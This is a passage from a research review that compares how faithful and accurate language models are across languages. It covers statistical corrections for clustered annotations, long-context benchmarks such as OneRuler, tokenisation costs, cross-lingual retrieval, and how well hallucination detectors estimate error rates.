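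This correction can be large. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) had a model solve sets of 100 maths problems generated from templates. The score typically varied by 2.7 points from set to set when every problem had its own template, and by 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Problems from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74, compared with only about 0.04 for tasks from the same code repository in a software test.

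Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage raised the standard error by a factor of 1.1 on a reading comprehension test with between three and four questions per passage, and by a factor of 3.05 on one with about 16. These factors correspond to design effects of about 1.2 and 9. MEMERAG averages 1.86 sentences per answer, so its design effect should be closer to that of the first test.

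Cruz Blandón and colleagues don't report the correlation, though anyone could calculate it from the labels they released. A design effect of 1.5, for example, would reduce the pooled chi-square from 18.0 to 12.0 and raise the p-value to 0.017. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58 if all answers are equally long. The result stays significant until the design effect reaches about 1.9. The design effect couldn't get that high if answers were equally long, but real answers vary in length, and the longest ones raise it.

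The same correction widens the interval for Hindi's lead over English to between 0.5 and 17 points. If we also leave out the few sentences that annotators found too hard to judge, the interval becomes −1 to 15 points, so the evidence that Hindi beat English depends on how those sentences are treated.

A design effect of 1.5 raises LLM-A's threshold from 16.8 points to 20.6, just under its observed gap of 21.6. But LLM-A wrote about 2.5 sentences per answer, so the same correlation would give it a design effect of about 1.85 and a threshold of 22.9, which is larger than its gap. LLM-B wrote only 1.3 sentences per answer, so its threshold needs little correction, and its gap is the only one of the five that comfortably exceeds the corrected threshold.

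### Giving each model equal weight

Weighting the five models equally leaves the order of the languages unchanged but narrows the gap between Hindi and Spanish from 8.1 points to 5.8. LLM-A and LLM-D, the least faithful models, produced 62% of the Spanish sentences but 51% of the Hindi ones, which lowered the pooled Spanish figure. Hindi still leads English by about 8 points.

The five models behind that average differ widely. Hindi was ahead of English by 20.5 points for LLM-A, 18.6 for LLM-C and 8.8 for LLM-B, but behind by about 4 points for each of LLM-D and LLM-E. If we treat the five models as a sample of the models someone might use, the 95% interval for Hindi's average lead runs from −7 to 23 points. MEMERAG therefore gives little reason to expect that a sixth model would be more faithful in Hindi than in English.

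### How many sentences a sound comparison needs

Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. Adapted to two languages with separate questions, the number of independent sentences needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d (80% power). With p at 70%, detecting a 10-point difference requires about 330 sentences per language. Halving the difference to 5 points quadruples the required sample to about 1,300.

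These numbers apply to one model and one pair of languages chosen in advance. Comparing all ten pairs of five languages raises them to about 540 and 2,100. For a single pair with a design effect of 1.5, they become roughly 500 and 2,000 sentences, or about 270 and 1,100 answers of MEMERAG's average length. MEMERAG has 50 answers per model in each language. At five and a half minutes each, annotating the 270 answers needed to detect a 10-point difference for one model would take about 25 hours per language, about the same time the researchers spent on all five models.

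*Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (2025) tested samples of 10 to 500 questions per language and concluded that 250 or more give reliable results, because accuracy stabilizes around that size. That may be enough for a rough score in one language. But if two languages both have a true accuracy of 70%, their measured scores on 250 questions each would differ by chance by up to 8 points in 95% of comparisons.

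Parallel data can reduce the number of questions needed. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question when both have answered the same set, because hard questions tend to lower both scores and the comparison cancels out this shared variation. The same method works for one model in two languages. If its scores on the two versions of each question have a correlation of 0.5, the study needs half as many questions as it would if the scores were uncorrelated.

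Differences between languages can be far larger than chance would produce. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, ran four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on XQuAD, which has the same reading questions in every language. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a reference answer. The standard deviation of each model's scores across languages was 5 to 12 points. Within a language, the standard deviation from resampling the questions and rerunning the model averaged only 0.7 to 1.5 points. The test measured the correctness of answers rather than their faithfulness.

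### What a significant difference means

A significant chi-square result means that the differences in MEMERAG would probably persist with new questions from the same five collections and the same models and annotators. The test can't separate the effect of the text's language from the effects of the questions, passages and annotators, which also differed between languages.

Qiu had the same problem with the software tasks. Models did better on some code repositories than on others, but after he adjusted for task difficulty, the share of the variation between repositories fell from about 3% to about 1%. Difficulty explained most of the apparent effect of the repository. Nobody has made a similar adjustment for the MEMERAG questions, and labelling more sentences wouldn't replace it. Labelling four times as many would halve the standard errors, but the Hindi and English questions would still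 not be the same questions.

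## Experiments that keep the content and change the language

Language affects how well models use a text, even when researchers keep the content the same or nearly the same. The effect is large for small models, very long texts and languages with little training text. It almost disappears when a large model writes a few sentences from a short list of facts. Models also do worse when the question and the passages are in different languages, and this drop is sometimes larger than any difference between languages. Most of these experiments count correct answers rather than sentences that the text supports, so they are better evidence of how well models read than of how faithful their answers are. Only one experiment includes Hindi.

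### Finding planted facts in long books

For OneRuler, Kim and colleagues hid short sentences in long books. Each sentence gives a "special magic number" for a keyword, such as 2140194 for "field", and the model has to find and report the number. Native speakers translated the instructions and 100 keywords from English into 25 other languages. The surrounding text came from one book per language, such as *Little Women* for English, *The Magic Mountain* for German and *Chandrakanta*, a novel from 1888, for Hindi.

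The search tasks come in five versions. In the simplest, the book contains one hidden sentence. Other versions add decoy sentences with different keywords, give one keyword several numbers, or have questions about more than one keyword. In the last version, no hidden sentence matches the question, so the right answer is "none". Kim and colleagues ran each version at four lengths, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 50 prompts per language at each length. They tested six models in all 26 languages: Gemini 1.5 Flash, o3-mini-high, and two models each from the Llama and Qwen families.

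At the two longest lengths, Polish had the highest average accuracy, at 88%. English came sixth with 83.9%, and the top ten languages were all Slavic, Romance or Germanic. Chinese was fourth from the bottom with 62.1%, and Hindi, Tamil, Swahili and Sesotho were also in the bottom six.

Low-resource languages fell further behind as the texts got longer. Kim and colleagues found that the gap between the five languages with the largest Wikipedias and the five with the smallest grew from 11 points at 8,000 tokens to 34 points at 128,000. The five with the smallest Wikipedias are Hindi, Tamil, Swahili, Sesotho and Danish. Danish did much better than the other four, so the gap for those four alone is probably larger. Kim and colleagues suspect that developers use little text in these languages when they train models to handle long inputs.

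Most grounded answers need far fewer than 128,000 tokens. The models in MEMERAG received five Wikipedia passages, which usually come to a few thousand tokens at most. The 11-point gap is therefore a better guide to ordinary question answering than the 34-point one.

Kim and colleagues call Polish's lead surprising and suggest only that training data, script, language family and tokenisation all play a part. Much of the lead over English comes from one model. At 128,000 tokens, o3-mini-high was right 92% of the time in Polish and 67% in English. Averaged over six models, that 25-point gap adds about 4 points to Polish's lead at that length. Polish's whole lead, averaged over the two longest lengths, is also about 4 points. I would not choose Polish over English for a real system on this evidence.

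### Different books, small samples and wrong "none" answers

OneRuler uses the same task in every language but hides it in a different book, and some of the errors come from the books. When asked in German for a magic number, Qwen2.5 7B answered 1600, because a character in *The Magic Mountain* lives "sixteen hundred meters above sea level". In Chinese, o3-mini-high answered 2 after noticing a passage in Lu Xun's *Call to Arms* about the two characters for "eat people". A book with more numbers, or stranger ones, makes the test harder.

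The books also differ in length. Kim and colleagues write that every book had to be long enough to fill the longest context, but by their own count nine of the 26 contain fewer than 128,000 tokens. The Ukrainian book has 41,056 tokens and the Korean one 12,279. If the researchers repeated or padded the text in some languages, the longest tests weren't equally hard.

Each score for one task, language and length is also imprecise because it is based on only 50 prompts. A model with a true accuracy of 80% could easily score from 69% to 91%. The averages are more reliable because they combine five tasks, two lengths and six models, or about 3,000 answers per language. If those answers were independent, a difference of 2 points would be significant. But the models faced much the same prompts, and if they all failed on the same ones, a difference of just over 4 points would be needed. Polish's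 lead over English is about that size, while the gap between English and Chinese is far too large to be due to chance.

Models often answered "none" when the number was in the text. Kim and colleagues tested this by removing the sentence that lets models answer "none" if they find no number. On the simplest task at 128,000 tokens, including the sentence lowered accuracy by 32%. o3-mini-high made this error most often, which probably explains some of its poor English score.

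These wrong "none" answers might help explain why Hindi does badly in OneRuler and well in MEMERAG. OneRuler counts a wrong "none" as a failure, but MEMERAG's annotators could accept such a reply as faithful, as one did with the Hindi answer about the noble gas. If models wrongly report finding no answer more often in Hindi, this would lower Hindi's score in OneRuler and raise it in MEMERAG. Testing this would require counts of wrong "none" answers by language, but Kim and colleagues report them by model instead.

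### Newer models and matched documents

The models tested in OneRuler date from 2024 and early 2025. In *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ramos, Alves and Martins (2026) ran the benchmark on Qwen3-1.7B, a newer but very small model, in ten languages that don't include English, Hindi or Polish. At 8,000 tokens the model scored between 98% and 99% in every language. At 64,000 tokens its scores ranged from 67.0% in Italian to 74.9% in Korean, with French at 68.8%, German at 69.5%, Spanish at 70.8% and Chinese at 74.0%.

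Chinese therefore did slightly better than the European languages on this model, although it came fourth from the bottom in the original study. The order also depends on length. At 128,000 tokens, the model failed almost completely in most languages. Extra training on long documents raised its scores at that length to 43.3% in Spanish, 40.1% in French, 29.6% in German and 24.0% in Chinese, which put Chinese behind again. A language's rank in OneRuler seems to depend heavily on the model and how its developers trained it.

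Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MGAL*, avoid the problem of different books by using United Nations reports in the organization's six official languages, including English, French and Spanish. Paragraph numbers and sentence counts match across languages, so a fact appears in the same place in every version. The tasks range from answering questions about a detail to writing a missing paragraph or a summary. Li and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

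Large open models matched the commercial ones in the higher-resource languages, but the commercial models did clearly better in the lower-resource ones. All six languages are major world languages, so "lower-resource" is relative. On the writing tasks, the models often produced fluent text that departed from the facts in the report or added unsupported claims, which is closer to a failure of faithfulness than missing a magic number is.

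### Why Hindi and Tamil text takes more tokens

Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens. Developers commonly build one in three steps:

1. They start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, while a character in the Hindi or Tamil script takes three.
2. They take a large sample of text, find the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often, and merge it into a new unit.
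3. They repeat this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The models in OneRuler have vocabularies of between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens.

The English word "water" begins as five bytes. The Hindi word for water, पानी, has four characters because the script writes these vowels as separate signs, so it begins as twelve bytes. Both could become a single token after enough merges. But a sample that is mostly English produces mostly English merges, so less common Hindi words stay in several pieces. A larger vocabulary or a sample with more Hindi reduces the difference.

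The tokeniser can matter as much as the language. Qwen's tokeniser splits the Tamil document mentioned earlier into 103,990 tokens, about two and a half times as many as Gemini's. At that length, the document fills four fifths of the space in a model that accepts 128,000 tokens, and a second document of the same length wouldn't fit. At the same price per token, reading the document would cost about two and a half times as much with Qwen's tokeniser as with Gemini's. The amount of computation can grow even faster, because one step in a standard model compares every token with every other, and that step would take about six times as much work.

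Newer tokenisers use considerably fewer tokens for some languages. Kim and colleagues found that a Tamil text of 128,000 tokens in an older OpenAI tokeniser took only 33,249 in the tokeniser for OpenAI's o-series models. They also list Hindi among the languages whose token counts often shrink the most compared with English. A 2023 warning about Hindi token counts may therefore be badly out of date for a current model, and developers can check by running a few of their own documents through its tokeniser.

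Token counts don't fully explain Hindi's low accuracy. In the main OneRuler experiment, the texts in every language had the same number of tokens, so models had less text to search in languages that split into more tokens, yet they did worse in those languages. Kim and colleagues then repeated the experiment, giving every model the same texts in each language regardless of how many tokens they came to. Hindi, Korean and Chinese were still near the bottom, even though their texts often came to fewer tokens than the English ones. English dropped to about eighth place.

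Splitting words into fragments could still do harm in other ways, such as by making their meanings harder to learn. To isolate this effect, researchers would have to train two models on the same text with different tokenisers, which OneRuler doesn't do.

### The language of the instructions

OneRuler also includes a test in English, Polish and Korean that keeps the book the same and changes only the language of the instructions. With an English book of 64,000 tokens, switching the instructions from English to Korean reduced average accuracy from 91% to 71%. With a Korean book of 128,000 tokens, switching from Korean to English instructions raised it from 61% to 78%. Polish instructions also improved accuracy with Korean books.

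This is stronger evidence than the main ranking because the books no longer differ. It also suggests some of Korean's poor result in the ranking came from the instructions rather than the book. For example, the Korean instructions may have made models more likely to answer "none", which would be a narrower problem than poor understanding of Korean.

Nobody ran this test for Hindi, but it could help explain the conflicting findings on Hindi. OneRuler's main experiment paired the Hindi book with Hindi instructions, whereas MEMERAG used English instructions throughout. If English instructions help with Hindi text as much as they do with Korean, Hindi had an advantage in MEMERAG that it lacked in OneRuler. Developers can easily try this by keeping the system's instructions in English and telling the model to reply in the user's language.

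### The share of training text

OneRuler only partly supports the obvious explanation for differences between languages, that models learn most from the languages they see most. Models did badly in all four low-resource languages, and the gap was smaller for larger models. But scores in Polish and Chinese differ by 26 points, although the two languages have similar numbers of Wikipedia articles (about 1.65 million and 1.47 million). Qwen's developers also put particular emphasis on Chinese in training. Script may matter as well. Models generally struggled with languages written in scripts other than Latin and Cyrillic, but they also did badly in Swahili and Sesotho, which use the Latin script.

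A cleaner test compares related languages that differ mainly in how much text exists. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models to turn the same short lists of facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian. Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany with about 25,000 speakers, is closely related to Czech and Slovak. Each of the 2,847 lists contained one to nine facts in the form "subject, relation, object". An LLM judge scored each output's faithfulness to its list from 1 to 5.

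This is also the only experiment here that measures faithfulness directly. The table shows the average scores. "Matching" means Czech for facts from the Czech data and Slovak for facts from the Slovak data, and "other" means the reverse.

| Models | English | Matching Czech or Slovak | Other of the two | Upper Sorbian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large (over 100 billion parameters) | 4.97 | 4.97 | 4.92 | 4.85 |
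| Medium | 4.94 | 4.91 | 4.87 | 4.29 |
| Small (under 4 billion) | 4.70 | 4.45 | 4.44 | 1.43 |
| All | 4.87 | 4.77 | 4.74 | 3.46 |

The large models were as faithful in matching Czech or Slovak as in English, and only slightly less so in Upper Sorbian. The small models lost a quarter of a point in matching Czech or Slovak and more than three points in Upper Sorbian. A shortage of training text can therefore greatly reduce faithfulness, but a large enough model avoids most of that loss on an easy task.

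The score of 1.43 exaggerates how much the small models invented, because Kochelka and colleagues also told the judge to penalise outputs in the wrong language and lists copied out unchanged. Between 21% and 35% of the small models' outputs had one of these problems, depending on how the models had classified the facts. Upper Sorbian accounted for only a quarter of the outputs, and the same models did reasonably well in the other languages, so they probably failed to write Upper Sorbian at all in most cases. The judge found invented content in 4% to 13% of the small models' outputs.

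In Upper Sorbian, the large models' fluency suffered far more than their faithfulness. They scored 3.53 for fluency and 4.85 for faithfulness, so they got the facts right in clumsy sentences. When a native speaker complains about the quality of a model's answers, the problem may be the wording rather than the content.

Kochelka and colleagues also tested whether models depart from information that contradicts what they learned in training. They made false versions of the lists by swapping names, places and dates. When the list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620. Such unfaithful outputs were rare, and false facts lowered the average score by only 0.05. So remembered knowledge may explain little of the difference between languages, at least when the model only has to put facts into sentences. A model has more room to add what it remembers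 when it answers a question from long passages.

Hindi is much closer to Czech than to Upper Sorbian in the amount of text available. If it behaves like Czech, a large current model should be almost as faithful in Hindi as in English on a task this simple. But Hindi has a different script and tokenisation problem, so someone should run the experiment in Hindi before relying on this prediction.

### Moving the question and the passages into English

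Liu, Trenous and colleagues (2025), in *XRAG*, tried to find out which part of a multilingual task causes models difficulty. They built questions from news articles published in the second half of 2024, after the models' training data ended. Each question requires information from two articles. For example, to say whether Germany or the United States won its first gold medal earlier at the 2024 Olympics, a model has to combine a German report on a swimmer with an English report on a relay. The model also receives six other articles on related topics as distractions.

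GPT-4o wrote the questions in English, annotators checked them, and professional translators put them into German, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic. Without the articles, the five models in the study got between 6% and 15% of the English questions right, so they could answer few of them from memory. A panel of three LLM judges compared each answer with a reference answer, so the scores measure correctness, not faithfulness.

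In the main experiment, half of the articles were in English and half in the language of the question. Liu and colleagues then changed the remaining material to English in three steps. Switching the question to English, so that the model also answered in English, raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 57.6% to 58.3%. Machine-translating the non-English supporting article then raised it to 61.2%, and finally machine-translating the non-English distracting articles raised it to 61.6%.

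They ran the same steps with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Command R+. The table shows the average number of points each step added across the four models, calculated from the published scores.

| Language | Question and answer | Supporting article | Distracting articles | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | +1.6 | +0.7 | +1.3 | +3.6 |
| Spanish | −4.1 | +3.8 | +3.4 | +3.2 |
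| Chinese | +1.6 | +4.7 | +0.5 | +6.8 |
| Arabic | +5.2 | +4.7 | −0.4 | +9.5 |
| Average | +1.1 | +3.5 | +1.2 | +5.8 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is reasoning over information in different languages rather than writing in a language other than English. On average, translating one supporting article helped about three times as much as changing the language of the question and answer, which supports their conclusion. Google Translate presumably made some mistakes, so perfect translations might have helped even more.

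Asking in English made all four models worse on the Spanish set and better on the Arabic set, which is partly why the average effect is small. With only 300 questions per language, many of the results for one model in one language could be due to chance. If a model's scores on two versions of each question have a correlation of 0.5, a change of up to about 6 points in such a result isn't significant. The three steps differ least in German, and I wouldn't draw any conclusion about their order there.

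The order of the steps also affects the result. The first step puts the question in English while one supporting article is still in Spanish, so its effect combines any benefit of English with the harm from a new language mismatch. Translating the articles first might have made the question look more important.

A separate part of XRAG suggests that the language of the question can matter a good deal. All the articles were in English, and only the question's language changed. Averaged over five models, accuracy was 49.6% with English questions, 45.4% with Spanish, 42.9% with German, 38.9% with Chinese and 36.0% with Arabic. Some of these losses occurred because models answered in English, which counted as wrong even if the content was right. Models rarely made that mistake in the mixed-language experiment.

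XRAG never tests a case where the question and all the articles are in German, or all in Spanish. It therefore measures how much performance drops when another language is mixed with English, but not how much it drops when everything is in German. Its answers are also only one or two sentences long, so it is a weak test of whether models' longer answers are less faithful in other languages.

### Do models work in something like English?

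One proposed explanation is that models convert text from every language into internal representations that resemble English, because so much of their training data is in English. Translating a passage into English would then remove a step in which the model can lose information. The gains from translating the supporting articles in XRAG fit this explanation.

These results also fit a simpler explanation, that models find it easier to combine texts in the same language, whatever that language is. XRAG can't distinguish between the two explanations because it translates only into English. In *CroSearch-R1*, Qi, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to search Wikipedia in English, French, Thai and Arabic, translated what it found into the language of the question, and had the model restate the useful facts. Without the translation and restatement, the share of correct answers fell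 from 40.9% to 38.5%.

That is only weak evidence for the simpler explanation, because the restatement may explain part of the result. Qi and colleagues themselves think that models represent a question and a document in another language too differently to match them well. If so, the remedy is to put both into the same language, which needn't be English.

Another objection to the English-based explanation is that internal representations shared between languages needn't be specific to any of them. A representation of "water" might look English to a researcher only because English words dominate the model's vocabulary. Accuracy scores, including OneRuler's Polish result and XRAG's results, can't show whether a model has an English-like core. To test this, researchers would have to change the model's internal representations directly and see whether its answers in several languages change in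 the same way.

Retrieved passages can reduce the differences in accuracy between languages. Qi and colleagues also tested models without further training on MKQA, which has the same questions in many languages. Without passages, Qwen2.5 7B answered 50.0% of the questions correctly in English and 35.8% in French. With passages, it answered 55.1% and 44.6% correctly, so the gap shrank from 14.2 points to 10.5. The gap for the 3-billion-parameter version hardly changed, from about 12 points to about 11.

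Both models scored below 17% in Thai and Arabic even with passages. The scoring checks whether the model's reply contains the reference answer, so a name with an unexpected spelling can count as wrong. The scores therefore probably understate the models' accuracy in Thai and Arabic.

### Searching for passages in another language

The search component can also fail badly when the question and the document are in different languages. Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Cross-Lingual Cost*, using laws and travel information from United Arab Emirates government websites. Every document existed in both Arabic and English. They kept one version of each, chosen at random, and then generated questions in a randomly chosen language, so it is unlikely that either language got the easier documents.

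They tested two widely used search models, BGE-M3 and Multilingual-E5. The table gives results for the legal documents. "Found" is the percentage of questions for which at least one of the top 20 passages contained the answer, and "correct" is the percentage that the whole system answered correctly.

| Question | Document | BGE-M3 found | BGE-M3 correct | E5 found | E5 correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
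| Arabic | Arabic | 92 | 67 | 88 | 67 |
| English | English | 86 | 68 | 88 | 70 |
| Arabic | English | 89 | 68 | 51 | 38 |
| English | Arabic | 56 | 30 | 41 | 22 |

When the question and document were both in Arabic, the system did about as well as when both were in English. This was also true for the travel documents, with 85% and 84% correct for BGE-M3 and 86% in both languages for E5. So Arabic itself did not lower accuracy here. With E5, the share of correct answers fell by around 30 points or more when the question and document were in different languages, whichever language the question was in. BGE-M3 failed only on English questions about Arabic documents.

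Amiraz and colleagues then limited the search to documents in the right language. The differences almost disappeared, even when the question was in the other language. The search models could therefore match an Arabic question to an English passage. They did worse at ranking Arabic and English passages in a single list, where passages in one language tended to displace better ones in the other.

Amiraz and colleagues fixed much of this by taking the top ten passages in each language instead of the top twenty overall. The share of questions with a useful passage rose by 3 to 5 points for BGE-M3 and by about 20 for E5, without a significant loss when the languages matched. This split is easy with two languages and an even mix of documents, but it is less clear what to do with ten languages, or when nearly all the documents are in one of them.

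Failed searches also show why accuracy is a poor measure of faithfulness. On the legal questions, the system was right only about 10% of the time when the search found no useful passage, while the model without any passages was right on 27% of the full set. Amiraz and colleagues had told the model to use only the passages, so declining to answer after a failed search would have been faithful but counted as wrong.

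Searching in only one language avoids the ranking problem but misses information. Liu and colleagues took real questions that people in Germany and Spain had asked chatbots and ran them through Google. According to an LLM judge, German results alone were enough to answer 59.8% of the German questions, English results alone 56.3%, and both together 71.5%. For Spain the figures were 57.9%, 48.4% and 68.9%. Adding English results to the local ones thus raised the share by 11 or 12 points. In XRAG's main experiment, models scored only 3 or 4 points lower in German and Spanish with mixed-language articles than with all-English ones. The gain and the loss were measured on different questions, but they suggest that searching in both languages is usually worth it.

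## Automated estimates of unsupported content across many languages

The largest studies of unsupported content rely on trained detectors and other automatic scores instead of human annotators. Most of them find that models do best in English and worse in languages with less text. The largest, covering 30 languages, finds no such pattern, but its design may have hidden real differences. None of these studies gives a figure for Hindi answers written from supplied passages.

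### A detector for 30 languages

A detector takes an answer and a reference text and labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported. Training one requires thousands of labelled mistakes, which are expensive to get from people, so researchers often have a strong model insert mistakes into correct text and mark them.

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) took about 30,000 English examples of this kind, with six types of error such as wrong names and invented events, and machine-translated them into 30 other languages. They then trained a version of Llama 3 8B on the translations in all 30 languages together.

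GPT-4 wrote up to two questions about every article selected from each language's Wikipedia. Eleven open models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters answered the 51,133 questions to provide answers for checking. German, Spanish and French had nearly 2,000 questions each. Hindi had only 367, because few Hindi articles passed the filters for length and quality.

The study gave the articles to the detector but not to the models, so it measures factuality more than faithfulness. It measures factuality imperfectly, because the detector can mark a true detail as unsupported if the article leaves it out.

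### From flagged tokens to a hallucination rate

Detectors miss some unsupported tokens and flag some supported ones, so ul Islam and colleagues corrected the raw count. Suppose the detector flags H of the N tokens that a model wrote.

1. Precision (P) is the share of flagged tokens that really are unsupported. The number of correct flags is therefore P × H.
2. Recall (R) is the share of all unsupported tokens that the detector flags. The correct flags are thus only a fraction R of the total, and the total is P × H / R.
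3. Dividing by all the tokens gives the hallucination rate: (P × H) / (R × N).

For example, if a detector with 75% precision and 60% recall flags 8,000 of 100,000 tokens, 6,000 of the flags are correct. Those 6,000 are 60% of all unsupported tokens, so 10,000 tokens are unsupported, and the corrected rate is 10% rather than 8%.

The models' estimated rates of unsupported content, averaged across languages, ranged from 7% to 12% of tokens. The two Gemma models had the lowest rates and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 had the highest. Among languages, Sindhi had the lowest rate (5.83%) and Hebrew the highest (16.81%). The rates didn't correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or its number of Wikipedia articles.

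The share of unsupported tokens didn't correlate with answer length either (r = −0.05). Models wrote longer answers in the languages they handle better, so those answers contained more unsupported tokens in total but not a larger share. Zhao and colleagues found that a smaller share of the content in longer responses was true, but they varied length in controlled experiments, whereas here it varied along with the language.

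Models that officially support more languages had higher estimated rates of unsupported content, with a correlation of 0.88 and a p-value of 0.049, which together imply only five data points. The models ranged from Gemma 2, which officially supports only English, to EuroLLM, which supports 35 languages. Their developers also made many other different choices, so the correlation is weak evidence that adding languages makes a model less accurate.

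### Why the correction can mislead

The correction multiplies the share of flagged tokens by P/R, so a language's result depends heavily on how the detector did in that language's test. This table shows the precision and recall on test answers into which GPT-4 had inserted errors, with the resulting multiplier:

| Language | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 91.6 | 87.8 | 1.04 |
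| Spanish | 95.9 | 85.3 | 1.12 |
| French | 91.6 | 89.4 | 1.02 |
| Hindi | 68.0 | 68.5 | 0.99 |
| Sindhi | 82.0 | 69.4 | 1.18 |
| Hebrew | 82.8 | 33.0 | 2.51 |

Hebrew's rate of 16.81% implies that the detector flagged only about 6.7% of Hebrew tokens. The correction raised the rate so much because the detector had found just a third of the errors that GPT-4 inserted in Hebrew. In Hindi, almost a third of the flagged tokens were not errors, but the detector also missed almost a third of the errors. These two problems offset each other, so the Hindi multiplier is close to 1 even though the detector was less precise in Hindi than in any other language tested.

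The multiplier also depends on who labels the test answers. For five languages, including German, ul Islam and colleagues paid people to label the answers in addition to using GPT-4's labels. With the human labels, precision in German fell from 91.6% to 58.2% and recall from 87.8% to 74.1%. The estimated rate for Aya-23 8B is higher in German than in Turkish with GPT-4's labels (11.5% and 10.6%) but lower with the human labels (8.7% and 11.9%).

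The paper argues that GPT-4's labels are good enough because the two sets of estimates correlate strongly (r = 0.83). But both sets start from the same flagged tokens and differ only in the multiplier, so they would correlate well even if the multipliers ranked the languages in the wrong order.

Another problem is that precision depends on how common errors are. If a detector catches 80% of unsupported tokens and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones, its precision is 87% on a test text where 30% of the tokens are unsupported. If the formula then uses that precision for ordinary answers in two languages with true rates of 5% and 10%, it gives estimates of 9.5% and 13.6%. Both are too high, and the second language appears to have only 1.4 times the error rate of the first instead of twice the rate.

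Test answers with deliberately inserted errors probably contain more errors than ordinary ones, so the study may have underestimated the differences between languages. A correction based on the false-alarm rate (F) would avoid this problem. It subtracts F from the flagged share, then divides the result by R minus F, which recovers 5% and 10% exactly in the example. It would still need a reliable false-alarm rate for each language.

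Finally, a model can get a low rate by saying little. Ul Islam and colleagues found that, of 60 answers by Aya-23 8B in German and Arabic, 10% contained repetitive text and 5% were some form of "I don't know". If models gave vague answers more often in Sindhi than in German, that would help explain why the rate for Sindhi was so low, but the study didn't measure how informative the answers were.

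### Answers written from a supplied article

In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) used their benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA, to test five models on 1,000 questions in each of four languages. The questions were based on Wikipedia articles that contain the answers word for word. When the models received the article, they performed clearly better in English than in the other languages.

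To train the detectors, they had GPT-5 mini rewrite correct answers with wrong facts, dates or numbers. Most of the changes were meant to be subtle. They then trained a small detector for each language on 4,000 questions, each with its correct answer and a false one. The table shows the percentage of tokens that the detectors flagged, followed by the percentage of answers with at least one flagged token:

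| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 3 / 7 | 9 / 17 | 17 / 52 | 36 / 60 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2 / 3 | 5 / 6 | 8 / 13 | 20 / 27 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1 / 2 | 3 / 4 | 8 / 12 | 17 / 26 |
| Cogito 32B | 1 / 1 | 5 / 6 | 7 / 9 | 18 / 18 |
| Cogito 70B | 2 / 3 | 5 / 6 | 7 / 8 | 15 / 19 |

The languages rank in the same order for all five models, whichever unit is used. The larger models do much better than the smallest one, but even the 70-billion-parameter model's rate of unsupported tokens is over seven times as high in Icelandic as in English.

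Some of this could be detector error, which Thoresen and Smart didn't correct for. The detectors mislabelled about 10% of tokens in German and Danish on a test in which half the answers were false. That is more than the share of tokens they flagged in any model's German answers. Thoresen and Smart don't report the accuracy of the English and Icelandic detectors, and they warn that false alarms may be more common in languages with less text.

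The results limit how much of the flagged text could be false alarms. The same Icelandic detector flagged 36% of the smallest model's tokens and 15% of the largest one's. If its false-alarm rate is similar for both models, that rate can't be much above 15%, so at least 20 percentage points of the smallest model's 36% are probably unsupported content. For the largest model, false alarms could in principle account for most of the 15%.

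The detectors' training may also favour English. Every correct answer in the training data appeared word for word in the article, so a detector could do well by checking only for exact matches. It would then flag correct answers that a model had reworded or put in a different grammatical case. This should happen more often in Icelandic than in English, because Icelandic nouns change their endings by case. A native speaker could test this explanation by checking a few hundred of the flagged Icelandic answers.

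Thoresen and Smart also suspect that tokenisation inflates the rates in low-resource languages, because words in those languages split into more tokens. This would raise the token rate only if unsupported words, such as unfamiliar names, split more than other words do. If every word splits into twice as many tokens, the flagged tokens and the total both double, so the rate stays the same. The answer rate is more easily inflated, since every extra token is another chance of a false alarm.

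### How detectors do on natural errors

Errors that a model inserts on request may differ from those models make by accident. In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) collected accidental errors in 14 languages for the *PsiloQA* dataset by asking 24 models hard factual questions without the relevant passage. GPT-4o then marked the errors. On 100 English answers, its marks agreed with human ones almost as well as three people's marks agreed with one another, but the paper has no such check for the other languages.

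Rykov and colleagues trained a detector on all 14 languages and tested it twice, once on new PsiloQA answers and once on Mu-SHROOM, the human-labelled test set from *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025). The scores measure overlap, or the number of characters that both the detector and the labels mark as wrong, as a percentage of those that either marks:

| Test | English | German | Spanish | French | Hindi |
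| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PsiloQA (GPT-4o's labels) | 70.7 | 55.0 | 66.2 | 56.4 | 61.2 |
| Mu-SHROOM (human labels) | 58.0 | 64.1 | 45.3 | 59.5 | 71.7 |

English drops from first to fourth, while German rises from last to second and Hindi from third to first. Some of this is chance, because the tests have only about 150 to 200 answers per language, but chance probably doesn't explain all of Spanish's 21-point drop. A detector's accuracy in a language doesn't seem to be fixed, although ul Islam and colleagues' correction assumes it is.

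Detectors trained only in English are a clearer problem because they can score much lower in other languages. On the PsiloQA test, one scored 43.3 in English, 40.1 in Spanish, 35.6 in French, 30.3 in German and 17.0 in Hindi. A product team will therefore learn very little from running an English-trained detector on Hindi answers.

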